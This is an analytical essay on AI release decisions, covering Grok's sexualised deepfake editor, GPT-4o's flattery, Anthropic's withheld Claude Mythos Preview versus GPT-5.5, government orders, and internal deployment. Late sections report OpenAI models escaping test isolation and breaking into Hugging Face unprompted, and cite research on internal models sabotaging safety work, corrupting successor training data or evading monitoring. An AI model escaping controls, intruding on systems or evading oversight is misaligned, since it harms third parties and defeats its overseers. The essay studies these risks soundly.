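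The figure for children is based on only 101 images. If the sample was random and the labels were right, sampling error alone would give a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. The larger figures aren't exact measures of abuse either, because the group counted swimwear as sexualised and some adult performers had asked Grok for pictures of themselves. But if only a tenth of the images The New York Times counted were made without consent, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak.

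xAI and X gained a great deal of attention. X's head of product said on 6 January that the network had just had its highest engagement ever, though he did not mention the images. Worldwide downloads of the Grok app in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. After lagging dozens of places behind ChatGPT, Grok entered the top ten free apps in Apple's store. Some of those people presumably came for other features, or out of curiosity about the scandal.

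Musk first blamed the users, saying they would face consequences for making illegal content. X removed some images and suspended some accounts. On 8 January it limited Grok's image creation on X to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of images, but critics said X was now charging for the abuse. On 14 January the company announced that nobody could use Grok's account on X to put real people into revealing clothing. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still produced sexual content in private.

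Governments reacted faster than they usually do. Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. California and the European Commission opened investigations. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened one on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its restrictions (Ofcom, 2026).

Penalties came much more slowly. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026) reports that British law limited what Ofcom could do about images made by standalone chatbots, so Ofcom was investigating how X handled the spread of images, not xAI itself. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and users' complaints, and Digital Policy Alert still listed it as under investigation. New law may matter more. An EU ban on tools for undressing people took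 effect in early December 2026, though Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) asks whether Europe needs new rules or should enforce the ones it already had.

### Harm to customers and harm to other people

OpenAI began to correct its flattering model within three days of completing the release. X took eight days to place any restrictions on the image editor and two weeks to restrict it for everyone on the network, even though it had known of the problem for at least six months.

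Part of the difference lies in who was harmed. ChatGPT gave the bad advice to its own users, who could complain to OpenAI or leave. The image editor's customers got the images they asked for, and the people harmed were the women whose photographs they altered. Many of these women had accounts on X, but closing an account would not have stopped other people from editing their pictures.

OpenAI also lost little by acting, because it had an earlier version of GPT-4o ready to restore, while X would have had to restrict a feature during what its own managers called record traffic. On 5 January or shortly before, Ofcom made what it called urgent contact with Musk's companies, and X introduced restrictions on 8 and 14 January, as the pressure grew. The timing is consistent with X responding to the threat of punishment, although an xAI employee had said on 1 January that the team was looking into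 tighter controls, and such changes take some time to build.

Commercial interest doesn't explain everything here. OpenAI removed flattery even though it pleased many customers, at least at first. Most large AI companies also wanted more users but had placed strict limits on editing pictures of real people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold that filters able to recognise children in pictures already existed, but that they slow the service, use more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Other developers accepted these drawbacks. Musk's dislike of restrictions probably mattered as much as the traffic did, and a formula that counts only profit and reputation would leave that out.

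### Learning from public use

The companies all defended themselves by saying that some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a product. After the flattery episode, OpenAI wrote that its tests would never catch everything and that real use helps it notice subtle problems. Doshi said much the same about Google's experimental releases. Musk said that if somebody tricked Grok into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately".

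The argument is sound for rare faults. If a new model seriously misleads one user in 100,000 each week, there is a 61% chance that it misleads nobody in a one-week trial with 50,000 people, so the developer would probably find nothing. Releasing it to 500 million people would expose the fault but would mislead 5,000 of them in the first week. A release to 1% of those users would mislead about 50, which may well be enough for the developer to notice. This is a good reason to release a product gradually, but OpenAI went from a small trial to all of ChatGPT in two days, and Google offered its experimental model to every free user within about a week.

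Learning from use works best when each mistake does little harm and the developer can see and undo it. A chatbot's irritating tone meets all three conditions. The flattering update met them for most people, who could laugh at the praise and wait for the old version to return, but not for somebody who stopped taking medication, because bringing back the old model would not undo the harm to that person's health. OpenAI's own testers had already told it that something was wrong, so it did not need 500 million people to discover that. It could have spent another week finding out what the testers had noticed.

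Learning from users is a much weaker defence of quick releases when it comes to dangerous abilities. Ordinary users' feedback can tell Google whether Gemini writes good code, but not whether it makes hacking easier, because attackers don't report their successes. One serious attack could also do too much harm for a later fix to help much. That is why OpenAI's week of tests on GPT-4o mattered even though the model passed. Google could have published its safety results on the day of the release and collected just as much feedback, so wanting to learn from users was never a reason to withhold them.

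Grok's image editor did serious harm, and X could not undo it by deleting posts that others had already copied. The harm was easy to see on X, where the pictures were public, but not in the separate app, where users made them in private. Plain requests were enough to produce the pictures. The companies had little left to learn about the fault, because their staff had described it months before the launch. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that explicit images were still on the platform, a year after the post that drew 27 million views.

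## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5: two decisions on similar hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite decisions about models that seemed about equally good at hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and decided not to offer it to the public. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to everyone on 23 April. This is a closer comparison than most, because companies that decide differently usually have different products or decide years apart.

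### Anthropic's decision of 7 April

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be very good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running the system by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

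Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (short fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

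Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview says that the company withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills, and that partners could use it only for cybersecurity. According to a footnote, the decision did not stem from the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks. Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed dangers such as biological weapons and models that act against their developers' wishes, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

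So Anthropic's written rules would apparently have allowed a general release. A company that is more restrictive than its rules require looks more cautious than one that only follows them. But Anthropic had published no threshold for this kind of decision, so outsiders could not tell what would have to change before it released the model.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. It worried that the model might damage its own systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Because Anthropic could still use the model for its own work, it gave up less by withholding it from customers than it would have by shelving it.

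### OpenAI's release and the first comparison

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards against misuse. A week later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. On AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6%, with overlapping error margins. AISI also ran both models on the 32-step simulated network attack that it later used to test Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. If the two models were equally able, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least that much about half the time by chance.

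Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start Anthropic had promised defenders was disappearing faster than expected. OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic, a competitor, of "fear-based marketing". Soon after GPT-5.5 came out, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, and restricted access to it. OpenAI could still consistently believe that Anthropic was exaggerating, but it evidently agreed that some hacking tools should not be available to everyone.

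The two companies differed more clearly over safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May stated that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. By then, OpenAI had been relying on its safeguards for GPT-5.5 for a month. Either one company was wrong about how well such safeguards worked, or OpenAI thought GPT-5.5 was weak enough for imperfect safeguards to suffice.

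Anthropic's decision not to put Mythos Preview on general sale also made releasing GPT-5.5 more attractive to OpenAI, which faced less competition for customers who wanted the most capable model they could buy. However, OpenAI could not defend the release by arguing that attackers could already use Mythos Preview instead, because few of them could get it.

### How similar the models were

AISI's first comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. The results changed considerably when it tested a newer version, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the newer version as the one Glasswing's partners received in April.

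| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert puzzles, early Mythos version | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| 32-step network attack, early Mythos version | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 32-step network attack, partners' version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Second simulated network, partners' version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking skills | 7 | 3 |

Ten attempts are too few to show that one model is better. If the models were equally able, Mythos Preview would still have a lead at least as large as six to three about 18% of the time. Epoch AI's estimate in the last row draws on about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, but its 90% ranges also overlap, at 3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5. However, Mythos Preview was far ahead on two newer tests that were hard enough to separate the best models, and Epoch AI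 concluded that it was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits.

Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws, which is a separate skill. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But those organisations were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free usage, so an older model might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. The startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented. In curl, a heavily inspected program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

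*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on the blog Schneier on Security, went further and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The curl result fits that view, but curl is a single program that other AI tools had already searched. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

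OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was probably about as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks, and an attacker needs both skills. OpenAI's decision is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed of what another company would have done with Mythos Preview.

### Danger as the explanation

The test results and Anthropic's actions are what we would expect if the company withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it was dangerous. Independent testers found a real advance. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI judged that even the early version could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had a way in, although the simulations had no active defenders, as in AISI's later test of Kimi K3. Anthropic let defenders use the model while keeping attackers out, and kept it restricted for another 47 days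 after the release of GPT-5.5, a weaker rival.

GPT-5.5 had caused no known catastrophe by June, and sceptics cited this as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview. This evidence is weak because GPT-5.5 had safeguards and was worse than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Fortune (2026) made a different objection three days after the announcement, that attackers with little technical skill could already launch automated attacks on thousands of systems. Withholding Mythos Preview could not remove that danger, but releasing it could have added to it.

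The way the restriction ended fits less well. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations to Project Glasswing and said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop the "highly robust safeguards" that a general release would need. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, a related model with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic may have been finishing its tests during that week, or it may have settled for weaker safeguards than it had described. Records of how well the filters worked in May and June, and of the standard Anthropic had set beforehand, would show which.

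### Scarce chips and fear of copying

A company without enough chips to serve a popular new model might withhold it and give safety as the reason. We would then expect a high price, few users and a general release once the company had more computing power or a cheaper model. Anthropic had reason to be short of chips. Dario Amodei said revenue had more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, which the company had not planned for. Prices also fell. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% below the price of Mythos Preview.

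But a company short of chips can raise its price or limit each customer's usage instead of turning away people who would pay $125 per million tokens. Anthropic also promised to give away up to $100 million of usage, enough for 800 billion tokens of output at its own price, when it could have sold that capacity. A shortage may have reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by waiting, but it doesn't explain the decision well by itself. Anthropic's internal forecasts could settle the matter by showing whether it had enough chips in April for a general release at the partners' price.

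A company that feared its model would be copied would restrict access in a similar way. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* describes the worst outlook for companies like Anthropic, in which competitors, mainly Chinese, train cheap open models on the answers of expensive models as soon as the expensive ones are released. Anthropic can watch about 50 partners under contract much more easily than millions of accounts. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5's filters also divert requests that look like attempts to copy it, so Anthropic was clearly concerned about copying by June.

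However, one of Glasswing's launch partners was Google, whose Gemini models compete with Claude. A company that mainly feared copying would be unlikely to start by giving a leading competitor access to its best model, even with contractual limits. Anthropic also kept selling its Opus models, which competitors could copy in the same way, though Mythos Preview was a more valuable target. If Anthropic had been ready to block copying well before it was ready to block hacking, and still waited to release Mythos Preview, that would be strong evidence against copying as the main reason for the delay.

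### Sales and publicity

Project Glasswing was also good for sales to large companies. Partners could try the model using credits, build it into their security work and then start paying. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, which uses its publicly available models to scan business customers' code. If sales were the main purpose, we would expect Anthropic to have chosen partners based on how much they might spend and encouraged them to use the model widely.

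The list of partners doesn't show whether Anthropic chose them for security or for revenue. Anthropic said that for most of the organisations it added in June, a successful attack could affect more than 100 million people, but organisations that important also tend to have large budgets. The terms of use are more informative. JPMorganChase could have used Mythos Preview for far more than security, and Anthropic would have earned more by allowing it. Anthropic also spent money on reports to volunteer maintainers who would never become large customers. Comparing the partners with equally important organisations that Anthropic passed over would show whether likely spending affected its choices.

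The last explanation is publicity, and the post on Schneier on Security called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". Publicity was especially useful to a company preparing to sell shares. If publicity was the main purpose, we would expect Anthropic's claims to go beyond the evidence and its details to be hard to check. There is some support for both. Anthropic kept most findings secret, which is normal before a fix exists, but it means outsiders have to trust its totals. The flaws were also often less severe than the model's own ratings suggested. In September Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared these ratings with the software maintainers' ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the model rated 91.5% of these flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

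The claims about exploits, on the other hand, held up in outside tests. Anthropic had also already disclosed in May that its reviewers confirmed only 62.4% of a large sample as serious, which a company interested only in headlines might not have revealed. It could have gotten most of the publicity by announcing the danger and releasing the model two weeks later. Publicity would be a more convincing explanation if Anthropic had lifted the restriction as soon as public attention faded.

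Several of these motives probably operated together. Stratechery accepts that Anthropic's caution over Mythos was justified and that its leaders sincerely believe their safety arguments, but notes that its policies have also repeatedly suited its business. The model's danger explains the restriction to security work better than any of the commercial motives. The commercial motives help explain why Anthropic could wait two months. Amodei said withholding the model had hurt the company commercially. That is plausible given how much customers later paid for similar models, but he has given no figure.

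### The chance of a useful head start

Withholding the model from the public would protect people only if defenders used the time to deploy protection. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they finish soon enough. Selected defenders receive the model immediately and finish deploying protection at a random time, with a constant rate $\mu$. Sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a rate $\lambda_S$, and the developer releases the model publicly after a time $\tau$. The defenders have to finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release.

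At any moment $t$, the chance that defenders finish just then is proportional to $\mu e^{-\mu t}$, and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is $e^{-\lambda_S t}$. Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole window gives

$$P = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \lambda_S}\left(1 - e^{-(\mu + \lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if the developer never released the model. The bracket is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 a year for defenders, who would take 146 days on average, and 0.95 a year for attackers, who would take a little over a year. These rates make the fraction 0.72. For the 63 days between Anthropic's announcement and Fable 5, the bracket is 0.45, so the chance of a useful head start is about 0.33. If the window closed after 16 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5,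 the chance would be only about 0.10.

Nobody has measured these rates, and the result depends heavily on them. The table keeps the attackers' rate at 0.95 and varies how quickly defenders deploy protection. The last column counts time from 24 February, when Anthropic began using the model internally.

| Average time to deploy protection | 16 days | 63 days | 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
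| 146 days (Commey's rate) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Two years | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Commey's window also ends when open weights are released, whereas GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 are hosted models with safeguards. Their releases gave attackers less than downloadable weights would have, so the actual head start may have lasted longer than either window. Whether GPT-5.5 ended it at all depends on what an attacker needed. GPT-5.5 was nearly a substitute for Mythos Preview in finding flaws, but not in producing working exploits.

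In Commey's baseline, the best length for the window was 1.72 years, far longer than Anthropic waited. He warns against reading this as a recommendation, partly because it was close to the two-year maximum he allowed. His more practical advice is to end the window when certain results are achieved, such as tested patches and protected systems. Anthropic instead tied the end to its own safeguards. That makes sense if the safeguards work, because attackers then gain little from the release even while the flaws remain unpatched. If users can get around the safeguards, the number of unpatched flaws matters a great deal.

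*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about defender-first release with a more detailed model. A defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from the patch to the flaw it fixes. Each attempt at a step succeeds with a probability that depends on how good that side's AI model is.

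Suppose each attempt with the old model succeeds half the time, except that shipping a finished patch always takes one round. On average, the defender then needs seven rounds to ship a patch and the attacker needs four to have an exploit ready. If both sides get a new model that always succeeds, the defender needs four rounds and the attacker two, so the attacker still finishes first. If only the defender gets the new model, both need four. Landolt and colleagues find that the gap between the two sides' models is what helps defenders. Neither releasing a model to everyone at once nor withholding it from everyone creates that gap.

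They also find that early access for defenders is the best policy for the laboratory, but much of this result follows from their assumption that the laboratory maximises the defenders' welfare minus its own cost of delay. The result therefore shows what a developer that cares about defenders should do, not whether a profit-seeking developer would do it. The estimates of what each generation of models can do are educated guesses from a panel of language models.

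### How many patches arrived

Anthropic reported its first results on 22 May, halfway through the 90 days it had allowed itself. By then, its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. There is no overall count of fixes, because companies seldom publish such figures. Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws it reported, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks shipped over five times as many patches as usual in its latest release.

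The record is more complete for open-source software, which Anthropic scanned itself. Openwall (2026) records the figures on Anthropic's public dashboard as of 22 May. The company had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and developers had patched 97, or 6%. Of the 530 that Anthropic counted as serious, they had patched 75. Anthropic noted that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches in its count, but it acknowledged that it was adding work to an overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

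According to Anthropic, serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. That patch time would fall in the top row of the table above, with a 96% chance of a useful head start. But the average presumably covers only flaws that developers had already patched, and 86% of the serious ones were still open. The true average must therefore be longer, but we can't tell by how much until developers deal with the rest.

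Outsiders could verify even fewer patches. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic's public list of individual findings included only 27 fixed flaws, according to VulnCheck. In September, Garrity found 202 fixes on the list, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. He suspected that Anthropic had not checked the list carefully. He also found 18 flaws that developers had patched before Anthropic told them, which suggests that others were finding the same problems while Anthropic's reports waited for review.

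By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws, including some found by other Claude models, and developers had patched 629 of them (12%). The share of real flaws patched is probably somewhat higher, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review and some of those may be false alarms. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and attackers can use it to find the flaw in systems that haven't been updated.

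During three weeks in May, customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that Anthropic had released. Anthropic explained that those companies were fixing their own code, while open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers. The open-source projects had too few people to check reports and write patches, and exclusive access to a model that was better at finding flaws did little to solve that problem.

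## Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and government intervention since June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that anyone could buy. Three days later the US government forced the company to withdraw it. From then on, developers deciding whether to release their strongest models also had to consider what officials would do, which makes those decisions harder to interpret.

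### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Fable 5 has filters that pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the filters would also divert some legitimate work. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

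On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

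Anthropic complied the same day but objected. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the letter gave no details of the security concern and the finding was minor. It added that perfect safeguards don't seem possible today, so applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. Two days earlier, Dario Amodei had argued that the government should be able to stop dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted this power to be set out in law and to follow a fair, transparent process, and that the order met neither condition. The two positions are consistent, but a company that asks for this power can't control how officials will use it.

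The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this filter flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and a share of its computing power for research.

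If the finding was as minor as Anthropic said, the new filter was an excessive restriction that inconvenienced programmers and protected hardly anyone, and the company would not have chosen it on its own. Officials may have known of something worse, but they have not published it. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a fragile truce. With a share sale ahead, Anthropic had good reason to accept terms that ended the dispute, whether or not they made anyone safer.

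### GPT-5.6 and a request from the White House

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June directing federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework for early access. Under the framework, companies could give the government powerful new models up to 30 days before a broad release (Fortune, 2026). The agencies were still working on it when two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

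OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it opened GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", Quartz (2026) reported.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to such a process as a long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI said it was complying because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Altman gave staff the same reason, according to The Information. OpenAI also cited safety, saying that one reason for releasing GPT-5.6 in phases was that tests cannot capture every way a model might be used. But it presented the limit on access mainly as the quickest route to a full release.

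A company that cared only about sales could have made the same calculation. Suppose a limited preview delays general sales by three weeks, and refusing it brings a 50% chance of an order like the one Anthropic received, which would stop sales for eight weeks. Refusing would then stop sales for four weeks on average, so the company would accept the preview.

The government reacted much more mildly to another OpenAI model. While Anthropic was still negotiating, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its restricted model for security work. The updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* could not establish why OpenAI was able to proceed, but cited reports that personality clashes had contributed to the order against Anthropic.

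Officials may have had a better reason. One benchmark is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, and the officials' concern had started with Fable 5, which was on general sale. But the order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. If permission to sell depends partly on goodwill, developers will work to please officials, which may do nothing to reduce risk.

### Why pressure makes motives harder to read

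The condition for withholding a model, used earlier for Google's chatbot, needs another term when a government is involved. A company will wait as long as

$$W < R + cH + G$$

where $G$ is the penalty it expects for defying the government. The other terms are still its loss from waiting, the damage to its reputation and the weighted harm to others. With the numbers used for the period after ChatGPT (60, 20 and 80), only a company with a weight above 0.5 waited. If a company also expects a penalty of 30, a weight above 0.125 is enough. At 50, every company waits, including one that cares about nobody else.

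We therefore learn nothing about a developer's concern for others when it obeys a direct order, and very little when it complies with a request that carries an implied threat. If 95% of cautious companies and 85% of purely commercial ones would comply with such a request, compliance raises the probability that a company is cautious from 50% to only 53%.

Choices a company made before the pressure began are better evidence. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, two months before the order. It had long shared models with government testers, but nothing on record suggests that anyone forced it to withhold this one. A company's objections can also indicate what it would otherwise have done. OpenAI's objections suggest that it would have released GPT-5.6 widely in June, relying on safeguards as it had with GPT-5.5. But objecting also pleases customers waiting for the model, so we shouldn't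 read too much into the wording.

### Safety measures that suit the business

Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, explained in June how Anthropic's safety measures also help its business. A laboratory can protect itself from cheap copies of its models by dealing directly with users, who then find it hard to leave, and by learning from their work to improve its next model. Thompson thinks this need for data helps explain why laboratories subsidise subscriptions. He cites an estimate that a $200 Claude plan buys $8,000 worth of usage.

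Thompson also discusses data retention. Anthropic had promised some business customers that it would keep none of their data, but with Fable 5 it began keeping everyone's for 30 days. It said it needed the records to study and block attempts to get around its safeguards, and that the change carried "real costs for us with customers". It also said it would not train models on the data. Thompson noted that Anthropic had done nothing to guarantee this, such as storing the data with another company. He expected it to start using the data eventually if customers didn't leave.

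The safety reason for keeping records is plausible, since an attacker may spread a harmful project over many requests that look innocent separately. OpenAI also reviews some accounts across conversations. The records would be valuable to Anthropic if it broke its promise and trained on them. Otherwise, keeping them brings little commercial benefit and may lose the company some privacy-conscious customers. If an outside company stored the records, customers wouldn't have to rely only on Anthropic's word, and the storage would probably cost Anthropic much less than losing those customers.

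Anthropic also restricted help with building other frontier models. At launch, Fable 5 was to give deliberately weaker help with tasks such as designing AI chips or the systems that train large models, and Anthropic would not tell users. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations made an average number of requests, the limits would have affected roughly 30% of their requests or more, a serious handicap for an AI laboratory using Claude in its research.

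After criticism, Anthropic kept the limits but stopped hiding them. Fable 5 now passes such requests to Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Competitors can more easily notice the limit and switch to another tool, but researchers with harmless projects can also see why their answers are worse.

The commercial motive looks stronger for these limits than for data retention. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a company with no interest in safety would also have wanted to enforce that ban. Anthropic said it was worried about developers without good safeguards, yet the policy in its system card made no exception for careful ones. An exception would have been hard to administer, though, because Anthropic can't easily inspect a customer's safety work.

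Thompson thinks Anthropic is sincere, and calls the fit between its policies and its profits "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". He compares the company to Apple, which has presented many self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. He finds Anthropic more worrying than Apple because people can choose not to buy a phone.

### When caution pays

When restraint also serves a company's own interests, it is weaker evidence that the company cares about others. But the restraint may last longer, because a safeguard that earns money can survive a bad year, a new chief executive or impatient shareholders that might end a safeguard based only on conscience.

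But profit also affects which safeguards a company chooses. The invented figures below describe a developer that gives harm to others a weight of 0.3.

| Measure | Effect on profit | Harm prevented | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records to catch misuse | +5 | 10 | +8 |
| Refuse to help competitors build models | +15 | 2 | +15.6 |
| Delay a release by two months | −20 | 40 | −8 |

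The developer adopts the first two measures, which together prevent 12 units of harm, and rejects the delay, which would have prevented 40. It can honestly say that both measures reduce risk, but it has rejected the most useful one and may be restricting competitors more than the danger justifies. Managers may not notice this bias, because people tend to look less hard for flaws in an argument that benefits them.

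### Models that only staff can use

When a developer withholds a model from customers, its own staff can keep using it, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview. Suppose a model would earn 100 in sales and save the company 80 in research costs. Shelving it entirely would cost the company 180, but withholding it only from customers would cost 100. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's figure of a fourfold average gain in staff productivity from Mythos Preview. Such a gain can help the company build its next model sooner, so a developer may still be extending its lead during two months without sales of the withheld model.

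The developer also keeps some of the risk. A model that helps to build AI systems may have access to the weights of other models and to the software that trains them. Charnock and colleagues write that such a model could distort safety research, insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the data used to train its successor. They add that thieves could steal the model, and that insiders could misuse it without anyone outside knowing.

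The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that such risks can affect outsiders. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack that company. Because the harm came from a test, withholding the models from customers would not have protected Hugging Face.

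Outsiders know little about how AI developers use their models internally. A California law requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice asks them to describe how they have used each model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information to disclose, and they propose a list. Its items include how much of a company's internal computing goes to these models, how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether the company has tested its monitoring by trying to fool it.

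Developers have reasons to keep some of this secret. Disclosing a sudden shift of computing power to internal use could alert competitors to a new project and prompt them to speed up their own, and details of the monitoring could help a model evade it. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to auditors or regulators. In one outside inspection, David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

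### OpenAI stops training twice

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the top level of hacking danger in its safety policy. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models OpenAI intended to release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold after the two weeks ended.

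OpenAI said the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. It estimated that monitoring models adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. Unlike a limited release, a pause in training delays the next model for staff as well as for customers.

That month, Anthropic said instead that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares, so they had similar reasons not to pause, but OpenAI's models had just attacked another business. OpenAI's pause may show that it was more concerned than Anthropic, or only that it had a more urgent problem to fix.

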